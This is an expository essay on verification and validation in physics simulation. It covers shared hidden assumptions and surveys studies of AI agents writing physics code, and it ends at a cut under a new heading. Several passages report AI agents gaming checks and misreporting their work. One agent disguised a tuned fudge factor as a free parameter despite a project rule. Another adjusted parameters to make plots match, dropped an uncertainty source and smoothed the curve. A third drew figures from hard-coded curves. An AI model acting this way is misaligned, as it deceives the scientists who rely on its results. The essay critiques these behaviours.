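At 90 degrees, the linearized pendulum program passes verification but fails validation. Roache (1998), in *Verification of Codes and Calculations*, a paper on simulating fluid flow, borrows earlier writers' description of verification as "solving the equations right" and validation as "solving the right equations". He gives the example of a program that assumes air has a constant density. It will give bad answers for a spacecraft re-entering the atmosphere at twenty times the speed of sound, but it may still pass verification. Roache also counts boundary conditions, initial conditions and symmetries as part of the model, so errors in them need not be errors in the program. He adds that one can validate only a calculation or a range of calculations, not a program as such.

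*Verification and Validation in Computational Fluid Dynamics* (Oberkampf and Trucano, 2002) traces the definitions of both terms to a scheme with three elements: reality, a conceptual model and a computer program. The conceptual model consists of the equations and their initial and boundary conditions. Verification compares the program with the conceptual model, and validation compares the program with reality.

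A derivation also starts from the conceptual model. Oberkampf and Trucano name two kinds of benchmark for verification, analytical solutions and highly accurate numerical solutions. A derived formula is an analytical solution, so by their definitions comparing it with its check code is verification, no matter how closely the two agree.

Roache also describes an intermediate case, in which someone compares a program for simplified equations with a program for the full ones. Agreement justifies the simplification but doesn't validate the result, because both programs may contain the same inadequate description of turbulence.

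### A particle on a segment

Suppose a user asks for the energy levels of a free particle on a segment of length 1, in units where ħ = m = 1. The wave function ψ obeys

−½ψ″ = Eψ,

but this equation doesn't determine the levels until someone decides what happens at the ends. If the ends are hard walls, ψ must be zero at both. The solutions are then sin(nπx), with energies n²π²/2 for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and the ground energy is π²/2, or 4.93.

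Now suppose the derivation starts from plane waves, e^(ikx), as many calculations for large systems do, and requires each wave to repeat after a distance of 1. Then k must be 2πm for some integer m, and the energies are 2π²m², the levels of a particle on a ring. The ground energy is 0, and the next level, 19.74, occurs twice, for m = 1 and m = −1.

The check code stores ψ at 100 evenly spaced points. To get the second derivative at a point, it adds the values of the two neighbours, subtracts twice the value at the point itself and divides by the square of the spacing. Shifting the whole array by one place is a compact way to find all the neighbours at once. NumPy's standard function for this moves the value that falls off one end to the other, which makes the last point a neighbour of the first and so imposes a periodic boundary condition that nobody explicitly wrote.

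Taking derivatives with a Fourier transform has the same effect. The program transforms ψ, multiplies by −k² and transforms back. The discrete transform builds every function out of waves that fit into the segment a whole number of times.

| Level | Hard walls | Plane-wave formula | Array-shift program | Fourier program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.93 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 19.74 | 19.74 | 19.73 | 19.74 |
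| 3 | 44.41 | 19.74 | 19.73 | 19.74 |
| 4 | 78.96 | 78.96 | 78.85 | 78.96 |
| 5 | 123.37 | 78.96 | 78.85 | 78.96 |

The Fourier program matches the formula to machine precision, meaning that only rounding errors separate them. Both are wrong about the ground state.

In the second and fourth rows, the formula also matches the right answer, because every periodic level above zero equals a hard-wall level with even n. A physicist who checked the formula against only one independently known value, 19.74, would seem to confirm the wrong model. Counting levels doesn't reveal the error either, since both models have 45 levels below an energy of 10,000. This agreement is also why periodic boundaries are a reasonable simplification for large systems, where the results depend on averages over many levels rather than on the ends.

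Checking conservation laws wouldn't reveal the error, because the total probability and energy of a moving wave packet stay constant in the program, as they would between walls. An animation would reveal it, because the packet leaves at the right end and reappears at the left when it should bounce back. The uncertainty principle would also reveal it. A particle that can't leave the segment has a position spread of at most ½, so its momentum spread is at least 1 and its energy at least ½, which rules out a ground energy of 0.

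The repair is small. In the shifted array, x = 0 and x = 1 are the same point, so forcing ψ to be zero there turns the ring into a segment with two hard walls. The lowest level is then 4.93.

### Grid refinement and manufactured solutions

With 100 points, the array-shift program gives 19.7327 for the second level, and the formula gives 19.7392. With 1,000 points the gap is a hundred times smaller, as expected in a grid refinement test of this type of program. This shows that the program solves the equation correctly on a ring.

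The method of manufactured solutions is a stricter test. As Roache describes it, the tester first chooses a function to serve as the solution. The function doesn't have to be physically realistic, but it needs enough structure to exercise every term in the equation. Substituting it into the equation gives the source term that would make it an exact solution. The tester adds that source term to the program, runs the program on finer and finer grids, and checks that the error shrinks at the expected rate.

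Roache and his colleagues first applied the method of manufactured solutions to about 1,800 lines of dense Fortran that a symbolic algebra system had written and nobody could have checked by reading. The method is also very sensitive. In one groundwater program, a less accurate formula in a single corner cell slowed the convergence of the whole calculation. According to *Code Verification by the Method of Manufactured Solutions*, a report from Sandia National Laboratories, the method can identify any coding mistake that affects the order of accuracy, the rate at which the error shrinks.

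Whether the method would detect the periodic boundary depends on the solution the tester chooses. A tester thinking of plane waves might choose sin(2πx), and the array-shift program would pass. One thinking of hard walls might choose sin(πx), which is zero at both ends. Its second derivative at x = 0 should be zero, but the program returns 628 with 100 points and 1,257 with 200, so the error grows as the grid gets finer. Roache points out that the chosen solution also defines the boundary conditions. The method therefore tests the program against the boundary conditions the tester has in mind, and a tester who shares the derivation's assumption will not see the fault.

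### Boundary conditions in code written by language models

Default boundary conditions appear in AI-generated code. In *Automated Code Development for PDE Solvers Using Large Language Models* (2025), a system wrote a solver for a substance that drifts and spreads in a moving fluid. The test used periodic boundaries on all sides, which the underlying library applies when the user sets none. The fluid moved 0.1 units per time step across a domain 100 units wide, so the substance would need 1,000 steps to cross it. A run that ended before anything reached an edge would look the same with almost any boundary condition. The paper states the default, and the system later generated two other kinds of boundary condition.

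Song, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Simulation Runs but Solves the Wrong Physics*, measured how often the problem is not in the open. They used MOOSE, a simulation framework in which each term of an equation and each boundary condition is a named object in an input file. A separate program can read those objects, reconstruct the equations and compare them with the intended ones. Song and colleagues gave 220 tasks to Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V4 Flash and let each model repair its files using the error messages. Between 39% and 40% of all the cases then ran while scoring below 0.85 out of 1 for fidelity to the intended physics. (The test for "ran" was lenient, since a file could pass by producing no error in the first two seconds.)

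When the models wrote files without any feedback, the main errors were mismatched boundary conditions and missing or extra terms. In one illustration, a substance diffuses around a cavity whose wall should let nothing through, but in the faulty version the wall absorbs the substance. The simulation still converges without a warning and produces a plausible picture.

Repairing a file can introduce such errors. If an error message mentions an undefined property, an AI model may delete the object that refers to it. When that object is the time derivative, the message disappears, but the simulation computes a steady state instead of the change over time that the user wanted to see.

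Feeding the differences in the equations back to the models lowered the share of cases that ran but were wrong to between 28% and 31%. But this feedback compared the code with equations that the model itself had extracted from the user's request. A boundary condition that the model extracted incorrectly would be wrong in both and would pass the comparison.

### The agent that rebuilt CLASS-PT

*Physics Is All You Need?* describes how an agent kept a wrong assumption for more than half of its working sessions and then used a tuned number to hide part of the effect. Its author, the physicist Nhat-Minh Nguyen, supervised Claude Code for 57 sessions over 12 working days. The agent wrote CLAX-PT, about 2,100 lines of code that compute nine power spectra describing how galaxies and matter cluster. Nguyen had the agent test every function against the established program CLASS-PT.

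The agent resolved ten of the 15 recorded issues without help. Some were convention errors, such as storing a matrix by rows when the required format stored it by columns. Others were mistakes in copying the algorithm, such as a grid with the wrong spacing. Each one produced a clear numerical mismatch, and the agent compared intermediate values with the reference until it found the source. Nguyen sped up two more fixes by noticing that a result had the right shape but the wrong size, though the text and the issue table differ on which two these were. The table also lists the introduction of the tuned number among the ten, so nine may be a fairer count of genuine code repairs.

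The wrong assumption concerned baryon acoustic oscillations, small wiggles in the power spectrum left by sound waves in the early universe. Large-scale motions of matter have since smeared the wiggles, and the calculation describes this with a damping factor that falls exponentially with the square of the wavenumber k. Astronomers work out a galaxy's distance from its redshift, which also depends on its velocity towards or away from us. The smearing is therefore stronger along the line of sight than across it. If μ is the cosine of the angle between a wave's direction and the line of sight, the strength of the damping is

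Σ²(μ) = (1 + f(2 + f)μ²)σ_v² + f²μ²(μ² − 1)σ_BAO²,

where f is the rate at which cosmic structure grows and the two σ's measure the typical displacements of matter. Across the line of sight this is σ_v², and along it (1 + f)²σ_v². With f = 0.7, the damping exponent is 2.9 times as large along the line of sight as across it.

The agent's code treated the damping as equal in all directions. This allowed it to compute the angular integrals in advance and store them as matrices, which works only if μ does not appear in the exponential. The three spectra without velocity effects soon matched CLASS-PT to better than 1%, but the six that depend on direction were off by 8% to 86%.

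For 33 sessions the agent adjusted coefficients, added angular terms and tried other integration rules. Each change improved one spectrum and made another worse. Early in the project it had found two branches in the CLASS-PT source, one with isotropic and one with anisotropic damping, and had chosen the simpler one. When Nguyen suggested in general terms that the structure of the code might be wrong, the agent reaffirmed that structure. It rewrote the calculation only after Nguyen mentioned anisotropic damping. In one session it changed the code to evaluate the spectrum at a set of angles and integrate numerically, and the errors fell to 1–2% or less.

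Two spectra still failed by 1–2%. The remaining error was in the simplest part of the calculation, which still used isotropic damping:

P(k) = P_smooth(k) + e^(−Σ²k²) (1 + Σ²k²) P_wiggle(k).

The agent responded to this error by multiplying the correction in brackets by an adjustable factor, α. With α set to 0.27, its code passed every test. A written project rule forbade fudge factors, but the agent presented α as a free parameter within an existing formula.

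But α had no counterpart in the theory, and setting it to zero pushed some errors above 1%, which indicated that it was compensating for a fault elsewhere. Including the anisotropic damping in this part of the calculation too removed the need for the patch after 50 minutes, and all nine spectra passed without any tuned number.

| Error | Comparison with CLASS-PT | How the cause came to light |
|---|---|---|
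| Conventions and units | Clear mismatch | Comparing intermediate values, sometimes with a hint |
| Isotropic damping in the angular integrals | Errors of 8–86% | The physicist named the missing physics |
| Isotropic damping in the simplest part, with α = 0.27 | Pass | Asking what α meant and setting it to zero |

Nobody could overlook the 86% error in the angular integrals, so the paper goes too far when it says that the tests missed all three problems that needed a physicist. The reference program showed that something was wrong, but the agent kept looking for a wrong coefficient when the fault was a wrong assumption. The tests stopped detecting the fault only after the agent had tuned a free parameter at the same point where the tests compared the results. Oberkampf and Trucano warn of this effect, noting that several errors can cancel and make a solution appear validated.

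*Physics Is All You Need?* recommends testing at several cosmologies, because a number tuned at one should fail at the others. This is sensible, but the project had such tests from the beginning, and α was caught another way.

Matching CLASS-PT verifies the calculation but doesn't test the approximation, because both programs stop at the same order, known as one loop. Nguyen reports agreement for wavenumbers up to 0.3 h/Mpc. *The Redshift-Space Galaxy Power Spectrum at Two-Loop Order* (Philcox, 2026) compared such formulas with high-resolution simulations. For one sample of bright red galaxies, the one-loop formula was adequate only up to 0.20 h/Mpc, and the two-loop formula was adequate up to 0.34. Above 0.20, two one-loop programs can therefore agree with each other and still predict the wrong power spectrum for such galaxies.

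### A motor that creates energy

Testing at more points doesn't always expose a tuned constant. In *LLM Agents as Suppliers of Physical System Models*, Frochte and Schmidt (2026) asked agents to build simulation models of devices from a description and measured data. For a battery-driven motor that turned a load, an agent delivered a model whose errors were 1.03 times the sensor noise in every experiment, including one not used for fitting. The model also passed five experiments that no agent had seen. Yet in the first experiment, the simulated motor drew 32.9 kJ of electrical energy and delivered 62.1 kJ of mechanical energy.

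In a motor of this kind, conservation of energy requires the torque per unit current to equal the voltage per unit speed, so one constant describes both. The agent treated them as separate constants and fitted each one. The torque constant came out right, but the battery voltage, resistance and inductance were all about 1.87 times too small. Dividing every term of the electrical equation by the same factor leaves the current unchanged, and the data contained only current and speed. More measurements of those two quantities could not have revealed the error, but checking the power balance would.

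Many other agents delivered models that did not fit their own data. Of 48 runs that used permitted components but failed the accuracy test on the simulated devices, 40 had already missed the threshold in the experiments used for fitting. In about half of those runs, the agent's report mentioned the deviation.

### Whether agents notice missing physics

Berman, Subramanian and colleagues (*Solver to System*, 2026) planted faults such as reversed signs and spurious terms in 32 simulation programs and asked models whether the physics was valid. Gemini 3.7 Flash judged 93% of cases correctly from the code alone when it reasoned at length. Whenever it recognized a faulty program, it also identified at least one of the altered lines. For 31% of the faulty programs that the older Gemini 2.5 Flash recognized, its explanation missed every actual defect. But many of these faults made the simulation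 blow up or oscillate, and a periodic boundary on a segment does neither.

*SciResearch-Eval* (Weston, Torres Contreras and Gongora, 2026) tested something closer to an inherited assumption. Agents had to determine how well a material conducts and stores heat, using a supplied simulator and up to four experiments of their own. In some tasks the simulator left out a real effect, such as a glued joint inside the sample, radiation from its front or heat escaping through its sides. The agents gave each property as a range they were 95% sure contained the true value.

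| Model, default settings | Ranges containing the true value | Named the missing effect |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 99% | 89% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 94% | 66% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 62% | 35% |

These figures cover only the tasks with missing physics. The other six models had between 20% and 56% of their ranges right.

Astra and the current Claude models predicted a further, hidden measurement within their stated range in every one of these runs, including those in which they got the material's properties wrong. Even when Opus named the missing effect, its ranges for the properties missed 23% of the time. Astra and Fable did better largely because they chose experiments in which the omission hardly mattered, such as gentle or brief heating. Heat loss through the sides, a boundary condition, was the hardest effect to diagnose. Astra named it in one of 33 runs and Opus in none.

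Advice to widen the ranges changed nothing, but more reasoning helped the newer Claude models. At its second-highest reasoning setting, Opus got 97% of its ranges right and named the missing effect in 92% of runs, but wrote about 13 times as much text. Older and open-weight models gained little or nothing from their highest settings.

All these agents had measurements from the real sample (itself a more detailed simulation), and the misfit was often visible. In the glued-joint example, the simulator's best fit put the conductivity 12% too low and missed some readings by up to 25 times the noise. An agent with only a plane-wave formula and an array-shift program gets no such warning, because neither result depends on the walls.

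## How a language model carries a choice from the derivation into the code

When one language model writes both a derivation and the code that checks it, a wrong boundary condition or a misplaced 2π can end up in both in at least five ways.

| Route | How both sides get the same choice | Pendulum example |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | The code uses the derived formula or a step that led to it | The program takes its frequency from the derivation |
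| Training | The model favours the same textbook version in both tasks | Both use θ instead of sin θ |
| Ambiguity | The model reads an unclear question the same way twice | Both take "period" to mean a single swing |
| Library | Both results depend on the same convention or default in a software library | Both pass k to a function that expects k² |
| Adjustment | The model changes one side until the results match | The program multiplies its times by a fitted constant |

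Several of these can operate at once, but it helps to tell them apart because a precaution against one may not prevent another. For example, hiding the derivation from a model stops it from copying a choice, but its training may still lead it to the same one.

### Copying from the derivation

A model that has just finished a derivation saves work by reusing its results in the code instead of starting again from the physics. The numerical check can then detect only errors made in the derivation after the step the code starts from.

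Suppose a derivation for the one-metre pendulum swaps g and L and gives a period of 19.7 seconds. A program that takes the frequency from the derivation, computes cos(ωt) and measures the time between peaks also gives 19.7 seconds. A program that solves the linearized equation of motion step by step would reveal the swap but not the small-angle assumption.

In *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory*, Woodward, Gao and colleagues (2026) separated mistakes in code from mistakes in the reasoning behind it. They gave physics problems to a small model with seven billion parameters and required it to write its final result as a Python function. A larger model then compared each wrong attempt with a correct solution, step by step, and compared the two programs.

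It sorted the errors into four types. Factual errors include misremembered physics and misread problems. Mathematical errors include lost signs and factors, and logical errors are invalid deductions. Executional errors occur only in the code. In one attempt, the derivation correctly gave an energy coefficient of 1/4, but the program used 1/3.

| Major errors per wrong attempt | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
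|---|---|---|
| Factual | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| Mathematical | 0.37 | 0.48 |
| Logical | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| Executional | 0.19 | 0.29 |

The fine-tuning further trained the model on worked solutions from another model, and the table covers the 20 problems on which this helped most. Executional errors made up 14% of the major errors before fine-tuning and 19% afterwards. Evaluating the derived formula separately would reveal these errors, because the result would differ from the program's output. The other errors were already in the reasoning, so a program that only transcribes the result will repeat them.

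Fine-tuning cut the number of wrong attempts from 1,499 to 493 and reduced the number of errors of all four types. Executional errors roughly halved. A frontier model may have a different mix of errors from this small one.

An agent can also copy from a paper it has found. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) gave five AI agents 50 unpublished research problems, most of which would take a world expert about a day or less. One problem concerned a black string, an elongated relative of a black hole, in four-dimensional spacetime. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 used formulas from a paper on a similar problem, but those formulas hold in five dimensions. In another problem, Claude Opus 5.5 took its initial data from a published paper, although the question specified different data. It did not make this mistake without web access.

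Copied errors can also spread through a project. GLM made a sign error early in a set of linked problems on electronic structure, and the error carried over into the later ones.

### Textbook defaults from training

A model can make the same choice twice without copying anything. Chandra and colleagues ran each agent once with web access and once without, and neither run had access to the other. In both runs, Opus 5.5 was wrong about how fast an infinite series converges, and GLM wrongly claimed that one problem was equivalent to another. The wording of the questions, which was the same in both runs, may have contributed, but the models' training is a likely cause. Many of the problems need detailed formulas from the literature, yet accuracy changed little without web access, which suggests that the models had memorized much of that literature.

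Liu and colleagues tested 39 models on QFT-Bench (October 2026), their benchmark of 75 quantum field theory problems ranging from graduate level to early research. They call an error a "strong-prior error" when a familiar result overrides the question or the model's own derivation. To count, the answer must be one that would have been right had the model kept to the question's conventions or to its own calculation.

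Kimi-K3's rescaled charge is their main example. A Noether charge is the conserved quantity that belongs to a symmetry, and its size depends on how one scales the symmetry transformation. The question specified a transformation with a factor of 1/e, where e is the strength of the coupling. It also defined an electric quantity Q and a magnetic quantity g. The model correctly derived

charge = Q/e + θeg/(8π²),

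where θ is a parameter of the theory. It then multiplied the whole expression by e, so that the first term would be the usual electric charge, and answered Q + θe²g/(8π²). If e is 0.3, this is only 30% of the requested value.

A check program that computed the charge in the usual normalization would match that answer to every digit. Other models reversed the sign of a result they had derived correctly in the question's convention.

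Agents show the same habit when they try to reproduce published simulations. *PRBench* (Qiu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes one such attempt, for a paper on the strong force that specified quarks by their mass. The agent instead used the hopping parameter, κ, as modern software commonly does. It then took the paper's symbol k to mean κ, although k stood for the string tension, which measures how strongly quarks are bound together. The resulting program mixed two incompatible sets of parameters.

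A remembered formula can also be right when the derivation shown is wrong. One QFT-Bench problem asked for the central charge, a number that characterizes a two-dimensional field theory, as a function of a parameter λ. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote an expression that implies a central charge of 2 for every λ. It then referred to "careful sign tracking" and gave the correct formula, which depends on λ. Liu and colleagues found that, averaged over the models, the reasoning shown did not support 7.2% of the correct answers. An AI judge made these assessments, and human experts agreed with it in 73% of a sample. A numerical check would confirm the formula in such a case without testing the derivation.

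### One reading of an unclear question

Chandra and colleagues found only after their final runs that two of their 50 questions did not fully specify the conventions. Their grading key accepts the conventions the agents chose.

Published papers have similar gaps, often leaving out starting values, grid details or the point where the calculation cuts off a series. Qiu and colleagues found that agents tended to fill such gaps with the most common choice instead of working out which one suited the paper. A model that does this in a derivation will probably make the same choice in the code, and comparing the two then can't show that the question had another reading.

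Spelling out every convention can also give away the method. Woodward and colleagues had a model add conventions to each practice problem so that all correct programs would print the same numbers. Some of these notes revealed too much, and after the researchers corrected them, accuracy on the affected test set fell from about 60% to 54%. A very detailed specification can therefore pass the derivation's choices to the person or model writing the check, even if they never see the derivation.

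### Conventions and defaults in libraries

The exact period of a pendulum contains the elliptic integral K(k), with k = sin(θ₀/2). The function for this integral in SciPy, a widely used Python library, takes k² as its input, not k. At θ₀ = 90 degrees, k is 0.707 and k² is 0.5. Passing 0.707 to the function gives a period of 2.664 seconds for the one-metre pendulum instead of the correct 2.368.

If a model uses this function to evaluate its formula and again in the check code, both results are 2.664. Switching to SymPy, a Python library for symbolic algebra, would not help, because its version also takes k². A program that steps through the equation of motion with sin θ does not call the function and gives 2.368.

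Qiu and colleagues report a related mistake in a simulation of very short laser pulses. Fourier routines require frequencies in a particular order, and the agent left out the command that rearranges them. This moved the centre of the pulse from zero to −500 femtoseconds and left almost no light in the required time window. The program finished without an error message. Comparing its output with the correct data made the fault obvious, but comparing two curves from the same faulty routine would not have revealed it, because they would have matched.

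### Adjusting the code or the plot

Sometimes the derivation and the code disagree at first, and the model changes one until they match. This hides the error without correcting it, as the factor of 0.27 did in Nguyen's study.

In a longer example, described in March 2026, the Harvard physicist Schwartz supervised Claude Opus 4.5 through a calculation using only text prompts. When electrons and positrons collide, they produce a spray of particles, and a number called the C-parameter describes its shape. The standard approximations break down at one point in the distribution of this number, known as the Sudakov shoulder. Claude had to correct the prediction there and compare it with EVENT2, an older simulation program.

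The plan contained 102 tasks. Claude summarized each one and read its earlier summaries before continuing, which helped it stay organized but could also carry a wrong formula into later work. It had trouble with factors of 2 and with sorting the simulated events into histogram bins. After a few attempts, the theory and the simulation agreed very well, and by the end of the third day a professional-looking 20-page draft was ready.

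When Schwartz then read the draft closely, he found that Claude had been adjusting parameters to make plots match instead of looking for the actual errors. When he questioned a term containing ln 3, Claude replied that it had only been masking the problem. A later plot had a convincing uncertainty band, but Claude had left out one source of uncertainty because it seemed too large, and had then smoothed the curve.

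The most serious error was the central formula borrowed from another physical system, because all the later results depended on it. Schwartz missed the error at first because the formula looked natural, and he needed hours to confirm that it was wrong. He then told Claude which part to rederive from first principles, and Claude corrected the formula and the later results.

Claude also simplified formulas in the code to fit patterns from other examples, which made one of its tests meaningless. The test compared the full prediction with a simpler part of it, in a limit where a correction called the Sudakov factor equals 1. But the code defined the full prediction as the simpler part multiplied by that factor, so the two had to agree in this limit whether or not the physics was right.

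Writing down the conventions did not solve the problem either. Claude kept returning to the textbook conventions even after Schwartz had made it record the non-standard ones he wanted.

### A leftover log(4π)

Schwartz also had GPT and Gemini check Claude's detailed calculations, and he took agreement among the three models as a good sign. The models caught some of one another's errors. For one ingredient, Claude had assumed that the C-parameter changes in proportion to a particle's momentum, when it changes with the square, and GPT eventually solved the integral. But in a few places all three missed the same terms. None seemed able to apply the MS-bar scheme correctly, and they could not work out what to do with a leftover log(4π).

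This is a typical convention error. Physicists often make an infinite integral finite by calculating it in 4 − 2ε dimensions, and the infinity then appears in the combination

1/ε − γ + log(4π),

where γ is about 0.577. The original minimal subtraction scheme, MS, removes only 1/ε, while MS-bar removes all three terms. A log(4π) that survives in an MS-bar calculation usually means that someone has mixed the two schemes or applied one of them incompletely.

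The effect can be large, since log(4π) is about 2.53. Many one-loop results contain log(μ²/Q²), where μ is the energy scale the physicist chooses and Q is the collision energy. Adding log(4π) to this is equivalent to multiplying μ by about 3.5. Physicists usually estimate their uncertainty by varying μ by a factor of two in each direction, so the error bars might not cover the mistake.

The final plot in Schwartz's paper looks similar to the one with the invented uncertainty band, but many cross-checks now support it. Claude didn't know which checks to do, so Schwartz had to name the standard ones, such as comparing the result with simpler calculations in the limits where those hold. Claude then did each check in about five minutes, and each revealed bugs in the equations or the code.

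### Circular checks in newer models

Models newer than Opus 4.5 also produce checks that can't fail. In *FrontierPhysics* (You, Ke and colleagues, 2026), physicists read the records of 168 attempts by GPT-6 Astra at research tasks. The grading system had failed 143 of these attempts, and the physicists found insufficiently rigorous reasoning in 48% of those.

One typical form was "circular self-verification", in which a check depends on the agent's own wrong assumption and so cannot reveal it. Circular checks account for only part of the 48%, which also includes agents that overlooked special cases. Some agents also failed to recognize the cause of a problem while debugging and kept adjusting the wrong setting.

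In the most extreme cases, there is no real calculation behind the match. Qiu and colleagues describe an agent that never completed the main stage of a quantum simulation and instead drew its figures from exponential curves with hard-coded decay constants.

### Agents that reproduce published papers

*PRBench*, from March 2026, is the primary source for many reports that AI agents fail to reproduce physics papers. Each of its 30 tasks, drawn from 11 areas of physics, requires an agent to write a paper's code from scratch. The best agent, which used GPT-5.3-Codex, scored 34% overall, and no agent fully reproduced any paper.

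The best agent's partial scores were 78% for understanding the method, 43% for the code and 21% for the accuracy of the results. Agents often described the right equations and then programmed them with a wrong sign, a missing factor of i or a simplified boundary condition. Comparing against a correct derivation could expose such errors, since they arise between the written method and the code. This would help less with the paper with the hopping parameter, where the agent misunderstood the symbols.

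Newer models still have difficulty reproducing papers. *PAPERBENCHX* (Wu, Tu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten agents on 93 papers from physics, chemistry, biology and robotics. The best agent, GPT-6 Astra, fully reproduced 13. On average, the agents scored 63% for building the model, 62% for running it and 43% for validating the result. In one task on an optical component, Astra earned full marks for running the simulation but only 42% for validation. The two benchmarks differ too much to measure progress by comparing their scores.

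*PHYRD* tests models on published derivations and on problems with changed theoretical conditions, where the familiar answer may no longer apply. Across five models, accuracy on complete problems ranged from 49% to 68% for the published derivations and from 19% to 74% for the changed ones. The highest score was slightly higher under changed conditions, so unfamiliar conditions are not necessarily an obstacle for the strongest models.

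### Fewer errors in the best models

The best models now make far fewer errors of this kind on well-defined problems. Twelve of the 39 models scored above 95% on QFT-Bench, and GPT-6.1-Sol answered all 75 questions correctly. In the tests by Chandra and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50 problems when it had web access.

Several more of Astra's answers had at first been marked wrong, but the experts who supplied the problems then found subtle errors in their own solutions. Astra had been right in every such case. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists regrade leading benchmarks and also found broken evaluations. According to You and colleagues' summary of that work, many apparent failures came from grading errors, incorrect reference solutions or ambiguous questions.

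Like numerical checks, marking answers against an expert's solution can miss a shared mistake. A mismatch prompted a second look, but an answer with the same mistake as the expert's solution would have counted as correct. Some of the experts had used AI tools to solve their problems, so shared mistakes are possible.

The types of error on QFT-Bench also change as models improve. The last two columns of the table are estimates that combine the share of each error type with the models' accuracies.

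| Error type | Share of failures, top half of models | Share of failures, other models | Share of all answers, top half | Share of all answers, other models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conceptual | 23% | 47% | about 1% | about 15% |
| Calculation | 22% | 19% | about 1% | about 6% |
| Strong-prior | 23% | 13% | about 1% | about 4% |
| Instruction-following | 32% | 21% | about 1.5% | about 7% |

Strong-prior errors are about a quarter as common in the top half as in the other half, while conceptual errors are about a fifteenth as common. Instruction-following failures often concern only the form of the answer, such as a missing box around it. Excluding these failures, strong-prior errors make up about a third of the failures in the top half and a sixth in the other half. These shares are rough, because the top half gave fewer than 80 wrong answers and an AI model classified them.

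A low error rate also depends on someone having posed the problem well. In *FrontierPhysics*, agents have to choose their own methods and approximations. Astra's numerical results passed all the tests in 39% of attempts at its highest reasoning setting, and Opus 5.5's did in 46%.

A derivation from one of the best models deserves more trust than an older model's, even before anyone checks it, but the model's own check doesn't necessarily add more. Suppose a model is wrong 2% of the time, and two independent wrong answers coincide 5% of the time. If the derivation and the check share no errors, agreement between them lowers the chance of error from 2% to about 0.002%. If they share half their errors, agreement lowers it only to 1%. The shared fraction may not fall as models improve, and the errors of different models tend to coincide more often as accuracy rises.

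## Programs written independently from the same specification

If one author derives a formula and another writes the check code without seeing it, neither can copy the other's mistakes. But both work from the same specification, so they may fill a gap in it the same way or use the same wrong equation.

Software engineers have studied this problem since the 1970s. In N-version programming, which Liming Chen and Algirdas Avizienis proposed in 1978, several teams write the same program from one specification without communicating. All the versions then run on the same inputs, and the system uses the majority's output. With two versions, a disagreement leaves no majority but can still serve as an alarm. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) gives two examples. The Airbus A310 had two programs for its flaps and disconnected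 the system if their outputs differed too much. On railways around Gothenburg, a difference between two programs turned the signals red.

Some engineers also proposed testing software by running two versions and accepting the output whenever the two agreed, which avoids the work of determining the right output for thousands of test cases. Two early experiments on N-version programming used this rule, and Knight and Leveson point out that it could have hidden any error common to both versions. Physicists use a similar rule when they trust a formula because a program reproduces it.

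### Why separate authors fail on the same inputs

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software Subject to Coincident Errors*, showed that programs written by separate authors need not fail independently. Of all the programs that programmers might write from a given specification, let θ(x) be the fraction that fail on input x. (This θ is not the pendulum's angle.) A program chosen at random fails on a random input with probability E[θ], the average of θ(x) over all inputs.

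Now choose two programs at random and run both on the same input x. Each fails with probability θ(x). Since the choice of one program has no influence on the choice of the other, both fail with probability θ(x)². Averaging over the inputs gives

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

The second equality is the definition of the variance. The first term on the right is the probability that both programs fail if their failures are independent. The variance is never negative, and it is zero only if θ is the same for almost every input. So unless all inputs are equally difficult, two programs fail together more often than they would if they failed independently.

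Suppose that θ is 0.2 on 5% of inputs and 0 on the rest. The average failure rate is then 0.01, so if failures were independent, two programs would both fail with probability 0.0001. The actual probability is 0.05 × 0.2², or 0.002, which is twenty times as high. The table compares this case with two others that have the same average.

| Where the programs fail | Average failure rate | Both fail | Compared with independence |
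|---|---|---|---|
| θ = 0.01 on every input | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 1 times |
| θ = 0.2 on 5% of inputs | 0.01 | 0.002 | 20 times |
| θ = 1 on 1% of inputs | 0.01 | 0.01 | 100 times |

A mistake in the specification produces the last row, because every program that follows the specification fails on the affected inputs. The result in the middle row can occur without such a mistake. Littlewood (1996), in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, explains that if one program has failed, the input was probably a difficult one, so the other program is more likely to fail too. In the middle row, the first failure raises the chance of a second from 1% to 20%. Fitting the beta-factor model to these numbers would give a β of about 0.19, although neither programmer influenced the other.

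The formula gives an average over all the pairs of programs that programmers might write. A particular pair may differ from that average and never fail on the same input.

Adding versions helps less than it would if they failed independently. Eckhardt and Lee considered programs that fail on average twice in 10,000 runs, and calculated how many would be needed for a majority vote to fail less than once in a billion runs. Five would be enough if failures were independent, but seventeen would be needed if the inputs varied plausibly in difficulty. On inputs where more than half of all programs fail, adding versions makes the majority more likely to be wrong. This would happen if most programmers misread an ambiguous sentence in the specification.

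### Using different methods

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to programs developed by different methods, such as different languages or testing procedures. Each method has its own difficult inputs, described by θ_A(x) and θ_B(x), and the result becomes

P(both fail) = E[θ_A] E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative, and the two programs then fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. If each method has θ = 0.2 on its own 5% of inputs and these sets don't overlap, the programs never fail together. If half of each set overlaps, they fail together on 0.1% of inputs, ten times the rate for independent failures. An overlap of one twentieth of each set would give the same rate as independent failures.

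Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, doubt that anyone could justify assuming a negative covariance in a real project. They mention one experiment that found a negative correlation but call it contrived. They also warn that a very different method may be worse, and that its extra failures can outweigh the benefit of the difference.

A derivation and a simulation differ from each other more than two programs in different languages do. Long algebra makes a derivation harder but may not matter in a simulation, while rapid oscillations can cause errors in a simulation with a coarse time step without complicating the algebra. These differences lower the covariance between how difficult a problem is for each method, but a missing boundary condition raises it by making the problem harder for both.

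### Twenty-seven programs for one missile problem

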